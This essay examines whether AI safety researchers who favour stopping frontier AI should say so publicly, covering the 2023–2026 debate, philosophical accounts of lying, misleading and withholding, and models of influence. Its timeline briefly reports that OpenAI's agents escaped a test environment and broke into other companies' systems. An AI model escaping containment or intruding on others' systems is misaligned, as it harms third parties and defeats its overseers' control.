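# Candor and reticence in public statements about stopping AI

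## The question and how it arose

Since 2023, people who work on AI safety have argued over how openly they should speak about stopping AI development. Some of them think that work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the effort to build stronger ones) should stop worldwide. Part of that group says something milder in public, or nothing, to keep influence with employers, colleagues and lawmakers. Critics consider this dishonest and think it has helped the race between companies to continue. Defenders answer that researchers may choose which of their views to press, and that many who stay quiet never wanted a halt.

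Suppose a safety researcher at a large AI company would prefer that every country halt frontier AI development, and a podcast host asks her what governments should do. She could say that they should halt it. Or she could recommend a law requiring companies to test new models, which she also supports and which has some chance of passing. The second answer contains nothing false, but a listener will probably conclude that she thinks little more than a testing law is needed.

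Nate Soares and Neel Nanda argued over nearly this situation in the comments under *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, a 2025 post in which Bagiński and Buteau urged laboratory staff who would prefer a ban to say so publicly. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Nanda is a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Soares wanted researchers who prefer a halt to mention it in passing, in a friendly tone, before or after whatever they had come to discuss. Nanda, who does not advocate a ban, said he sticks to true statements in interviews that go beyond technical matters, and avoids topics on which he can't say anything useful. He conceded that listeners who assume he is telling them everything he thinks may draw wrong conclusions, but he thought the practice was worthwhile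 despite this. As he understands it, companies let staff talk to journalists only while they trust them not to cause a damaging headline.

### Denying, answering and volunteering

The podcast case raises three questions that people in this debate often treat as one: whether the researcher may deny her view, whether she must state it when asked, and whether she must bring it up unasked.

Hardly anyone defends denial. A guest who believes that AI development should stop but tells the host that it should continue is lying in the ordinary sense. Even people whom critics accuse of excessive tact usually say they would not do this.

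Answering is harder, because a true reply can still mislead. How badly it misleads depends on what the audience expects. Nanda thinks listeners should always assume that a person speaking publicly, above all for a large company, is holding something back. If everyone did assume this, the researcher's remarks about testing laws would deceive few people. Soares doubts that they do. He said several elected officials had remarked to him that people at the laboratories do not ask anyone to shut them down, and had drawn conclusions from it.

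Most of the disagreement is about whether researchers should volunteer their views. People aren't blamed for keeping most of their beliefs to themselves, so a duty to speak unasked needs a special justification. Soares argues that alignment researchers who say nothing seem to approve of the companies' work when they may not, because companies justify continuing partly by pointing to alignment research. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Candor here means stating one's actual view on stopping AI publicly, plainly and without being asked. Strategic reticence means withholding or softening that view to keep influence, without saying anything one thinks is false. A reticent researcher can therefore follow the rule against denying her view, and might even answer a direct question about it, but still fall short of what Soares asks.

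Some accusations of lying settle these questions by definition. In October 2023, Leahy and Gabe, two advocates of a stop, counted as lying any concealment of a belief that predictably leaves others believing something false. A reader who accepts this definition has already conceded much about whether people must answer questions candidly and volunteer their views, before hearing an argument for either.

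People can also state a view candidly without campaigning for it. Under the same 2025 post, an Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable wrote, with about 70 percent confidence, that a global moratorium of a few decades would be a substantial improvement on the status quo, but added that this was not a change to campaign for in 2025. Conversely, people can argue for a policy they think is achievable while preferring a stronger one. This is called second-best advocacy, and whether it is honest depends on what the advocate lets others believe about the stronger preference.

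### Stop, pause and pace

Stopping frontier development means halting it indefinitely; writers in this debate also say "ban", "moratorium" or "shut it down". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known early proposal in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He also wanted a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use to train a model, lowered as training methods improved, and he wanted states to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

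To pause is to halt for a time, or until some condition is met. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies would not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. The difference between a pause and a stop is not always clear. Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, so a pause that lasts until somebody solves the problem might last decades.

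Pacing AI development means controlling its speed without necessarily halting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. People who want a stop and people who want pacing can both say "we should slow down", so a listener cannot tell from that sentence which one the speaker wants.

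Responsible scaling policies (RSPs) let a developer continue scaling its models but commit it to add safeguards, or to halt, when the models reach stated levels of dangerous capability. RSPs became the subject of the 2023 quarrel because someone who supported a stop could sincerely endorse them as an improvement, while others heard an endorsement of scaling.

The Overton window is the range of policies that people can propose publicly at a given time without others dismissing them as extreme. Much of the case for reticence rests on it. Leahy and Gabe described reasoning they kept hearing in private. People thought a halt would be best but infeasible, so they would argue for something feasible. They expected that endorsing a policy outside the window would make others take them less seriously on the feasible proposal, so they would be tactical about what they said, short of outright lies.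 Leahy and Gabe objected that the window consists largely of what respected people are willing to say, so people who wait for it to move help hold it in place. Whether speaking out lowers a person's credibility and whether waiting holds the window in place are both empirical questions, and the answers could differ between speakers.

### Who speaks and who listens

Laboratory staff attract most of the attention because they know the systems firsthand and their employers can withdraw permission to speak. Researchers at universities and nonprofits have more freedom, though some depend on the laboratories for access or on a small number of foundations for money. Policy advocates work in legislative offices and risk losing invitations. Funders rarely speak on podcasts, but Leahy and Gabe singled out Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for much early work on AI safety, arguing that people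 of lower status adjust what they say to the behaviour of funders and leaders. If they are right, the foundation's silence could explain why many other people stay silent.

The audience for these statements has changed more than the speakers have. In August 2026 Sanders (2026), a United States senator, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that almost every day brought a new story of their companies losing control of the technology. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026, each worded differently, in which between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a poll that September whose headline finding was that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

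### From the pause letter to the calls for pacing

The main steps in the dispute were these:

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute published its six-month pause letter on 22 March. Yudkowsky replied in *Time* shortly afterwards that six months would not come close to sufficing and that governments should shut development down.
- October 2023: Leahy and Gabe accused people in the AI safety community of lying, because they praised RSPs in public while believing in private that development should stop.
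- 2025: Soares renewed the call for bluntness in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, addressed especially to people who work in AI policy. The same year the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.
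- July 2026: More than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development should that become necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems.
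- September 2026: Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, and the heads of the main rival laboratories agreed with him the same day. A few days before, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

In 2023, even proposing to slow AI development could carry risks for the speaker. Leahy and Gabe complained that Amodei had used Anthropic's RSP to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an already extreme position, and that everyone racing to build the technology now used the same framing against them. A sympathetic reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about using evidence and calculation to do good, expected Yudkowsky's article to fail and the whole field to lose credibility. These accounts are evidence of fear more than of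 actual harm. Another reader reported that friends outside the field had found the danger intuitive, though at least one thought the article overwrought. More than 31,000 people have signed the pause letter, so the risks of speaking plainly did not deter everyone.

By late 2026 the companies' leaders were asking for a slowdown themselves. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, traced how this happened over nine hours on one Saturday. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls, wrote "Dario is right"; Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier"; and in the evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. Berkowitz described a forced pause of the kind Sanders wants as the "more extreme" alternative. Pacing has thus taken the place that RSPs held in 2023, as the moderate proposal that makes a halt look extreme.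 Employees can now call for a slowdown, but not a stop, without going further than their chief executives.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He likened Amodei's proposal to braking to 50, whereas he thought the only safe course was to stop the car. In November 2026 Amodei published a second essay, in which Anthropic committed to waiting 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it in research to improve later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that 50 had been too generous and that 85 would have been fairer.

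### Silence that conceals nothing

All of this matters only for people who want a stop, and the main alternative explanation for silence is that many researchers do not. Nanda asked his critics to remember, before concluding that laboratory staff had been corrupted, that "disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis". He doubts that a ban is politically achievable or that governments would implement one well, and he does not think alignment is so hard that every plan short of a ban must fail. An OpenAI employee in the same discussion opposed a pause because it would deprive people of AI's benefits and let unused computing power accumulate, allowing a sudden jump once the pause ended, but would happily support a ban on dangerous superintelligence alone. New frankness may also explain less of Amodei's change of position than it seems to. He still holds that pausing "made little sense" in 2023,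 when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. If so, he disagreed with a pause then rather than holding back support for one.

A researcher may believe that a well-run worldwide halt would be better than the present race, but also that no such halt is available and that pushing for one would waste effort. Both camps claim this position, which lies between wanting a stop and rejecting one. Nanda comes close to holding it and treats it as a reason to advocate something else. Soares replies that feasibility is beside the point, because officials who hear that insiders would rather everyone stopped will understand the danger better, whatever policy they then adopt. Whether the researcher on the podcast is hiding anything when she recommends a testing law depends on whether the host was asking about the best outcome she can imagine or the best advice she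 can give.

Outsiders have few ways to tell reticence from disagreement. In 2025 Nanda said he would be shocked if more than 50 of the thousands of laboratory employees could be persuaded to call publicly for a shutdown, and Soares agreed that 50 might be hard to reach. The 1,200 signatures of July 2026 do not test that guess, because the employees asked for the means to slow down and left open whether anyone should use them. Surveys can give better evidence, but they have to distinguish support for slowing from support for stopping. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, a total that counts Amodei's supporters together with Yudkowsky's.

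## When keeping quiet about a belief is dishonest

Most of the people whom Leahy and Gabe accused of lying in 2023 had said nothing false. Philosophers disagree about what counts as a lie, which determines whether the accusation holds, and about whether lying is worse than other ways of leaving someone with a false belief, which affects how much the accusation matters. Their distinctions still help clarify what a researcher who favours a halt may say or leave unsaid when she talks about AI in public.

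### Lying, misleading and withholding

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) says that, on the traditional definition, a person lies when she makes a statement to someone else that she believes is false, intending him to believe it. A true statement can therefore be a lie. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking that he is somewhere else. The prisoner has lied, even though the comrade happens to be in the cemetery.

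Someone who makes no statement can't lie in this sense, so "lies of omission" are not lies. The exception is when a convention makes silence an answer. Californian courts held a prospective juror guilty of perjury for not raising his hand in response to questions, because state law treated that as a negative answer. Saying something true in order to mislead is not lying either. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she went out with him the night before.

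Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued in a 1977 paper on the intent to deceive that lying, unlike other deception, breaks faith with the hearer. On their account, a speaker asserts something only if she thinks the circumstances justify her hearer in taking her to believe it. A robbery victim who tells the thief that he has no money therefore does not lie, because the thief has no grounds for expecting the truth. Nanda thinks listeners should assume that company employees are holding something back. If listeners do assume this, an employee does not break faith with them by leaving things out. But they have no reason to expect falsehoods from her, so the same argument would not excuse denying a belief she holds.

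Chisholm and Feehan thought of deception much more broadly. They held that a person can deceive someone by causing him to acquire or keep a false belief, or to lose or never gain a true one. She can do this by acting or by letting it happen, so an adult who leaves a child's belief in Santa Claus uncorrected deceives by omission. They did not require that she intend it. Some critics think this goes too far. Someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is differs from someone who thinks it is Riga, and these critics count only producing the second kind of error as deception.

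### Whether hiding a belief is lying

Leahy and Gabe count any concealment that predictably misleads as a lie. Their definition drops most of the traditional conditions for lying, since the speaker need not say anything she disbelieves, or anything at all, and need not intend to deceive. It is close to what Chisholm and Feehan called deception.

The first reply to the post, which got by far the most votes of any comment, objected to the word "lie". The commenter agreed that hiding beliefs this way is misleading and arguably dishonest, but said people do not generally call it lying. He complained that the definition left the other side defending a loaded term, and thought the post would have been much better if it had used "mislead".

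Some scholars do use "lying" almost this broadly. The psychologist Paul Ekman counted withholding information as lying if the aim is to deceive. Sissela Bok, author of *Lying* (1978), defined a lie as any intentionally deceptive message that someone states. Both definitions require an intention to deceive, and Leahy and Gabe reintroduced that requirement later in their post, where they accused people of "lying for personal gain" when they speak mainly to mislead others about their beliefs, and do so to gain influence. That charge fits Bok's definition, but it is harder to prove because it concerns the speaker's purpose.

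A definition of dishonesty that doesn't require an intention to mislead covers too much. A podcast guest who never mentions that she is a vegetarian predictably leaves most listeners with a false belief about her diet, and nobody objects. If she is also an AI researcher who favors halting AI development, her silence about that is different only if listeners could reasonably expect to hear about it. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that people in a conversation assume the others are giving as much information as it calls for. So if the host asks what governments should do about AI and she doesn't mention a halt, a listener will conclude that she has no stronger proposal in mind than the ones she gave. He wouldn't conclude anything about her politics if the host had only asked how her experiments work.

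### Whether misleading is any better than lying

If the philosopher Jennifer Saul is right, replacing "lying" with "misleading" would do little to soften the charge. In *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), she argued that deliberately misleading someone is no better than lying to him, other things being equal, so a person who feels she has to deceive might as well lie, except in a few special contexts such as testimony under oath. Saul gave an example in her 2021 talk *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*. If she claimed to be an expert on statistics, she would be lying. If she mentioned that she had appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission panel, hoping that people would take her for an expert, she would be saying something true but misleading them just as much.

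*Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* (Barber 2019) reconstructs Saul's argument. If the distinction between lying and misleading matters morally, the two must differ in outcome, motive or method. The outcome and motive can be identical, which leaves the method, and Saul thinks the choice between a false statement and a misleading true one matters no more than an attacker's choice between a knife and a gun.

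How someone deceives does sometimes matter, just as asking for a neighbour's bicycle differs from taking it at night, even if the owner would never notice. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin holds that lying is a distinctive wrong because people need to be able to rely on the exact content of words, for instance when they make promises or describe experiences that others are inclined to doubt. *Better lie* argues instead that misleading is usually worse than lying, because a misleader exploits her hearer's willingness to work out what she means as well as his willingness to accept what she says.

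Barber thinks both sides put the boundary of dishonesty in the wrong place. On his account, a speaker is dishonest when she *expresses* something she knows to be untrue, either in words or through a hint she wants her hearer to recognise as a hint. Scattering a neighbour's rubbish to make him think there are foxes about is deceptive, but it is not dishonest in this sense because it expresses nothing.

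Saul's claim covers only deliberate deception, and a reticent researcher may foresee that listeners will underestimate her worries without intending it. One way to tell whether she intends it is to ask whether her plan depends on their mistake. If she recommends a testing law because a vote is coming and her time is short, she loses nothing when listeners learn that she would prefer a halt. If she recommends it so that officials will take her for a moderate and keep inviting her, her influence depends on their mistake, and she is misleading them deliberately. The people Leahy and Gabe described expected to lose credibility if others knew what they wanted, so their plan depended on the mistake.

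### Five things the researcher might do

Suppose again that the researcher on the podcast favours a worldwide halt and also supports a testing law. The table below applies each account to five things she might do. It has no column for Saul, whose claim is about how bad a deception is, whatever people call it.

| What the researcher does | Traditional definition of lying | Chisholm and Feehan on deception | Barber on dishonesty | Leahy and Gabe on lying |
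|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that governments should not halt AI | Lie | Deception, if listeners believe her | Dishonest | Lie |
| Talks about testing laws when the host asks about a halt | No lie | Deception, if listeners conclude that she opposes a halt | Dishonest, if she wants them to hear a "no" | Lie, if listeners will predictably misread her |
| Says nothing about a halt, because nobody asks | No lie | Deception by omission, if she lets a false belief stand | Not dishonest | Lie, if her silence predictably misleads |
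| Argues for a testing law, having published her preference for a halt | No lie | Possible deception of people who missed what she published | Not dishonest | No lie, because she hides nothing |
| Argues for a testing law and hides her preference | No lie | Deception by omission | Dishonest, if she implies that testing is enough | Lie, if listeners predictably misjudge her view |

The evasive answer has a close parallel in American law. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer had asked Bronston whether he had ever held a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company once had one, and left out his own. The Supreme Court ruled that a literally true answer was not perjury, however misleading, and that it was the lawyer's job to press the point. Barber finds this concession peculiar even in a courtroom. The rule suits a podcast badly, because listeners can't cross-examine anyone and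 the host may not notice the gap. The researcher can also say that she does not discuss the subject in public, an honest option that Bronston lacked. Listeners may guess why, but she has not steered them toward a false answer.

Whether an answer is evasive can depend on what the speaker thinks the other person is asking. In Barber's example, Mark has just separated from Laura. When a friend asks where she is, Mark truthfully says that she is away on business. This is honest if the friend only wants to know where she is, but if his tone shows that he is also asking whether everything is all right, the answer falsely suggests that it is. An interview guest who recommends a testing law answers honestly if the host wants to know which current bill deserves support, but perhaps not if the host wants to know how worried she is.

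The commenter who objected to the word "lying" also defended campaigning for a second choice. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour, he wrote, can campaign for $15 because it is more politically feasible. He saw nothing dishonest in this unless the campaigner is dishonest about the $20 elsewhere. The example settles the case of a researcher who has published her preference, but it is less conclusive if she hides it.

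Most people would probably forgive a wage campaigner who wanted $20 but only ever mentioned $15. Voters expect campaigners to ask for what they can get, and they don't take a demand for $15 to mean that $20 would be too much. But a testing law implies that companies may keep building stronger models as long as the models pass. Leahy and Gabe complained that listeners drew this inference from endorsements of responsible scaling policies. A closer wage analogy would be an economist who believes that $15 leaves families in poverty, but tells a legislature that $15 is a responsible figure and doesn't mention the poverty. A researcher who supports a testing law could avoid misleading people by adding one sentence saying that she would rather see a halt, but that this law would help in the meantime.

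### The case for speaking unasked

These definitions separate honest from dishonest ways of speaking, but they don't show that anyone has to speak. Arguments for a duty to volunteer one's beliefs usually begin with expertise. *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* argues that experts have obligations because people depend on them for information, and because experts invite trust by telling people things and advising them. If so, a researcher who gives interviews or briefs officials owes more than an engineer who has never spoken publicly. Leahy and Gabe thought that a person's position matters too, and especially addressed leaders, funders, an organisation's first ten employees and anyone responsible for more than a tenth of its staff.

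Expertise is a stronger basis for a duty to describe the danger than for a duty to endorse a remedy. A safety researcher knows much more than the public about how models misbehave, but perhaps no more than a diplomat about whether states would honour a ban. Williams-Jones (2026) argues in *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* that institutions owe the public an honest justification for decisions made in its name, out of respect for people's ability to understand reasons and uncertainty. This duty applies more clearly to companies and governments than to their employees.

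The size of the danger is a second reason, and it has a legal model in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman, and later killed her. The Supreme Court of California held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her. The duty overrode an ordinary promise of confidentiality. It rested on the therapist's special relationship with the patient and on information that the victim lacked.

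An AI researcher who expects a catastrophe also has a professional connection to its source. Her information is less exclusive, though, because Yudkowsky and others have been warning the public for years. But the public doesn't know how many insiders would rather stop, and depends on them to find out. A duty to warn also requires less than candor about stopping. A researcher could fulfill it by saying that she thinks AI might kill everyone, without saying what she thinks governments should do.

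High stakes can also count in favour of silence, since a person who cared only about consequences would hold back if doing so really did lower the risk of extinction. Leahy and Gabe recognised this argument but said that people should be honest even if, from their own point of view, honesty raised the chance of disaster. They believed, though, that honesty would lower it.

Bok proposed a test for this kind of reasoning. Someone tempted to deceive should first look for a truthful alternative, then weigh the moral reasons for and against deceiving, and finally ask how a public of reasonable people would judge the deception, including people in the position of those being deceived. She thought a democracy could justify deceptive practices only if citizens could debate them openly and consent to them in advance. Unmarked police cars meet this standard because drivers can know that the police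 use them and still accept the practice.

Bok wrote about lies, but her test also applies easily to reticence. A laboratory could announce that its researchers discuss only their technical work in interviews, and most people would accept that. Officials would be unlikely to consent to a practice in which advisers who want a halt present themselves as content with testing so that officials will keep listening.

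### The case for keeping quiet

People are usually entitled to keep their politics to themselves. The secret ballot protects voters from employers and others with power over them, and few political views are more exposed to that power than a laboratory employee's view on banning her company's main product. A right to privacy allows her to decline to answer, but not to create a false impression. It also weakens when she seeks influence over the policy on which she keeps her view private. Legislators in most democracies, for example, vote in public.

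Uncertainty is another reason to hold back. Someone who thinks a halt would probably be better, but changes her mind every few months, may fear that audiences will mistake her view for a firm demand. She can reduce that risk by saying how confident she is, as the Anthropic employee who wrote about a global moratorium did. Uncertainty justifies silence mainly when a person has no settled view.

Professional roles raise a harder problem, and the most thorough argument based on them comes from outside the AI debate. Stephen John (2018), in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, denied that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. As Figdor (2023) explains in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, John held that non-experts accept a scientific claim because they think scientific institutions work well enough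 that the claim meets scientific standards, and that claims meeting those standards deserve belief. An individual scientist's private beliefs play no part. A spokesperson for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change may therefore properly report a consensus that she doubts, and a scientist convinced by evidence that nobody has reviewed may be wrong to assert her conclusion.

John's argument helps a researcher who speaks for an institution and makes that clear. It is also a reason not to present a preference for a halt as a research finding. But a recommendation for a testing law isn't a research finding either, so the argument gives her no reason to state that recommendation while hiding her preference for a halt.

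John argued that insincere speech can be proper, using the example of a biology teacher who believes in creation but teaches evolution. Figdor replies that the teacher would lose her job if she refused, and that sincerity remains a virtue where people can say what they believe without fear of reprisal. On that view, a role is a better excuse for an employee whose company might dismiss her than for an independent researcher.

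John also argued that openness and honesty can backfire. Many people have a mistaken picture of how science works, so when someone released climate scientists' private emails in 2009, ordinary conduct looked to them like fraud. Since audiences also treat admissions of uncertainty as signs of incompetence, he thought that experts might sometimes "well-lead" them, using inaccurate statements to bring them to true beliefs. His example is a shepherd who has seen one wolf and shouts that a pack is attacking. The villagers come running, rightly believing that the sheep are in danger. John rejected only "wishful speaking", in which experts have political or other motives unrelated to knowledge for asserting claims that are not well established.

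A reticent researcher can make a similar argument. An official who hears her call for a shutdown may dismiss her and go on underestimating the danger. If she asks for testing instead, he may form a more accurate view of AI, though he will be more mistaken about what she believes.

Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, observed that well-leading cannot work if the experts tell their audience what they are doing, so it fails Bok's test. It also works only on people who already trust the experts, and it can destroy that trust if they find out. Figdor argued that well-leading treats people's beliefs as means to an end, which was John's own complaint about wishful speaking. Figdor also argued that scientific institutions now compete with many others for public trust, and that openness is one of the ways they can earn it. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative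 obligations of expert authorities*, likewise rejected John's position as paternalism about knowledge.

Moore also pointed out that ordinary people rarely judge experts directly, and instead rely on legislators, journalists and campaigners to scrutinise experts for them. When a reticent researcher misleads one of these intermediaries, everyone who relies on that intermediary is misled too. According to Soares, elected officials drew conclusions from the silence of laboratory staff, and those officials were such intermediaries.

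### Honesty about when one would not be honest

Yudkowsky proposed a code of honesty in *Meta-Honesty* (2018), five years before he called for governments to shut down AI development. Previously, his rule had been never to say anything literally false, which he compared to Ursula Le Guin's wizards, who may withhold the truth but do not state falsehoods. The rule is hard on people who can't quickly find a true and polite reply to "How are you?" He also made exceptions to it, since he would lie to the Gestapo about Jews hiding in his attic. Always answering "I can neither confirm nor deny" would not solve the problem, because to protect a secret he might someday have, he would need to give that answer to almost every question now.

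Yudkowsky suggested that people should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and also completely honest about when they would lie or mislead. Anyone may ask them about hypothetical cases, and they must describe accurately what they would do. In return, questioners must not use the hypotheticals to extract facts. Pace (2019), in a review of the essay, gave sample answers, including that the speaker might tell outright falsehoods to help a friend whom a corrupt government had unjustly imprisoned. Yudkowsky insisted that being willing to admit to a lie later is not enough to justify it, and that people should deceive only in cases they would defend publicly, a condition close to Bok's.

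He had come to doubt his old rule partly because of a paper on seven experiments with 3,883 participants. Speakers often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell a well-meant lie, while listeners often thought the opposite. The experiments concerned kind lies rather than policy advice, but they give some reason to distrust speakers who judge their own omissions harmless.

A rule against literal falsehood also leaves room to mislead. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argued that words are ambiguous enough to make the line between literally true and literally false hard to draw. Someone who wants a halt can follow the rule and still praise scaling policies at length, in defensible sentences, without mentioning that view.

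A researcher who followed Yudkowsky's code would not have to announce that she favours a halt, but she would have to answer truthfully if an interviewer asked, "If you thought AI development should stop, would you say so on this programme?" She might reply that she would not raise it while she worked for her company, and that she would decline a direct question rather than deny her view. If she would be willing to let a senator believe that a testing law was enough, she would have to admit that too. Listeners would then know how much to read into her silence, though only if someone thought to ask. She could go beyond the code by publishing the same answers on her website.

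An employee who refuses to say whether she supports a halt keeps her view private only if colleagues who oppose one also refuse. Yudkowsky thinks that consistent refusals can work for narrow subjects, such as which submarines carry nuclear weapons, and stopping AI development may be narrow enough. But employees who oppose a ban already say so in public, as Nanda does, so a colleague who refuses to answer gives people reason to think she supports one.

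If she told an official that she keeps some policy views back, he could still weigh her arguments for a testing law, because those arguments don't depend on what else she wants. But he could no longer treat her moderate tone as evidence that the people closest to the technology are only moderately worried. If she would lose most of her influence by telling him, then most of it came from his misreading of her tone.

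## How speaking out or holding back changes influence and coordination

A researcher who wants AI development to stop may be able to keep quiet without deceiving anyone, but she still has to decide whether keeping quiet does any good. The usual argument for reticence is that her job lets her reduce the danger in other ways, and she might lose it by speaking out.

### A break-even calculation

Let G be the good a safety researcher would do by making a public statement about stopping AI, p the chance that she would lose her role for making it, and V the good she would do by staying. She does more good by speaking if G is greater than p × V. V should include only what she would achieve beyond her next-best job, because she could usually continue her work at another organisation. p should also include the chance that she keeps her post but is no longer invited to the meetings where people make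 decisions.

Suppose that, in arbitrary units, G is 8 and V is 100, and that p is 10 percent. The expected loss from speaking, pV, is 10, which is more than G, so she should keep quiet. A modest change to any one of these numbers can reverse the answer.

| Situation | G | p | V | p × V | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 10% | 100 | 10 | Keep quiet |
| Her employer is more tolerant than she thought | 8 | 5% | 100 | 5 | Speak |
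| She could do much of the same work elsewhere | 8 | 10% | 70 | 7 | Speak |
| Her statement persuades more people | 12 | 10% | 100 | 10 | Speak |
| It persuades more people but also angers her employer more | 12 | 15% | 100 | 15 | Keep quiet |

Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely enough to tell the rows apart, so careful people can reach opposite answers in good faith.

Soares and Nanda disagree about all three quantities. Soares thinks G is large. He wrote that even 12 respected people inside one laboratory would affect which views their colleagues treat as reasonable. Nanda considers a ban politically out of reach and expects little from calls for one. On p, Nanda stresses that companies withdraw permission to speak from staff they don't trust. Soares replies that the heads of laboratories and Nobel laureates already call the situation dangerous, so a company that punished an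 employee for saying the same in passing would be a much worse place to work than the next best option. If he is right, p and V are not independent, because a high chance of punishment is a reason to think the job is worth less.

Nanda made a different point about V in the comments under *Safety researchers should take a public stance*. He sees no great reason for people to work in a lab if they think a ban is the most important thing to push for. He thinks people who prefer incremental approaches may do harm by sacrificing their influence there. The calculation is therefore hardest for people who want a stop but think their technical work matters more than campaigning for one.

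The risk of speaking out also depends on what the speaker says. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Now that chief executives also want a slower pace, calling for a slowdown is probably less risky than calling for a stop.

### Saving influence for later

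V usually includes influence over future decisions, which is easy to overestimate. James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, and watched officials who doubted the Vietnam War acquiesce in it. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) described the "effectiveness" trap, in which these officials gave way on the current issue to stay effective on later ones. If a researcher makes this calculation every year and keeps quiet every year, she never uses the influence she is saving for the question of stopping AI, and should not count it in V.

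Thomson also described how the administration made dissenters comfortable. George Ball, an undersecretary of state, became the in-house devil's advocate. Colleagues periodically asked him to make his case, everyone felt they had given it a full hearing, and the escalation continued. Doubters also dealt with the public, because their own doubts made them good at soothing critics. Thomson allowed that things might have got worse faster if Ball had said nothing or left earlier. His account therefore doesn't show that insiders achieve nothing, but it suggests that being listened to is poor evidence of influence.

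An adviser who tries to protect the value of her advice can also reduce it. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision maker but still has a reason to distort what she tells him. In a version adapted to AI, an official thinks there is an even chance that a halt is necessary. The adviser has evidence that is usually right. She may be honest, or she may be a zealot who recommends a halt whatever the evidence. After the official acts, he learns whether a halt was necessary, revises his opinion of her and consults her again on a new question.

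In the final round she has no reputation left to protect, so an honest adviser reports what her evidence shows. If that evidence is right 90 percent of the time and the official thinks there is a 50 percent chance she is honest, her recommendation of a halt raises his estimate that one is necessary from 50 to 63 percent. If he is 90 percent sure she is honest, it rises to 83 percent. A better reputation therefore gives her more influence, so she wants to protect hers in the first round. But zealots recommend halts more often than honest advisers do, so recommending one lowers her reputation even if she turns out to be right. If she cares enough about later decisions, she has an incentive to advise against a halt whatever her evidence shows, and an official who understands this learns nothing from her advice.

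When advisers care less about their reputations, some information still reaches the official. He may even benefit, because zealots moderate their advice and he learns something about whom to trust. Morris found that either the gains or the losses could be larger.

The direction of the distortion depends on which bias the listener suspects. An official who meets a campaigner from MIRI may suspect zealotry, as in the example. If he meets an employee of a large AI company, he is more likely to suspect that she favours her employer. Someone speaking for the company would be unlikely to call for a halt, so doing so should make her more credible to him, although not to her managers. Blunt speech may therefore reduce the credibility of activists but not of laboratory staff.

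### What a listener infers from silence

If 60 of 100 experts support stopping AI and a fifth of those say so publicly, an official hears from 12 supporters. To estimate total support, he has to divide 12 by the share of supporters he thinks would speak out. If he assumes nine in ten would, he infers about 13 supporters. If he assumes half would, he infers 24, and if he knows the true rate, he infers 60. With the same reticence among experts, he greatly underestimates support in the first case and estimates it correctly in the last.

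The same assumption affects how he interprets any one expert's silence. Of the 88 silent experts, 48 (about 55 percent) want a stop, so he can infer almost nothing from an expert's silence. If nine in ten supporters had spoken, only 6 of the 46 silent experts would want a stop, and he could reasonably take silence as a sign of disagreement.

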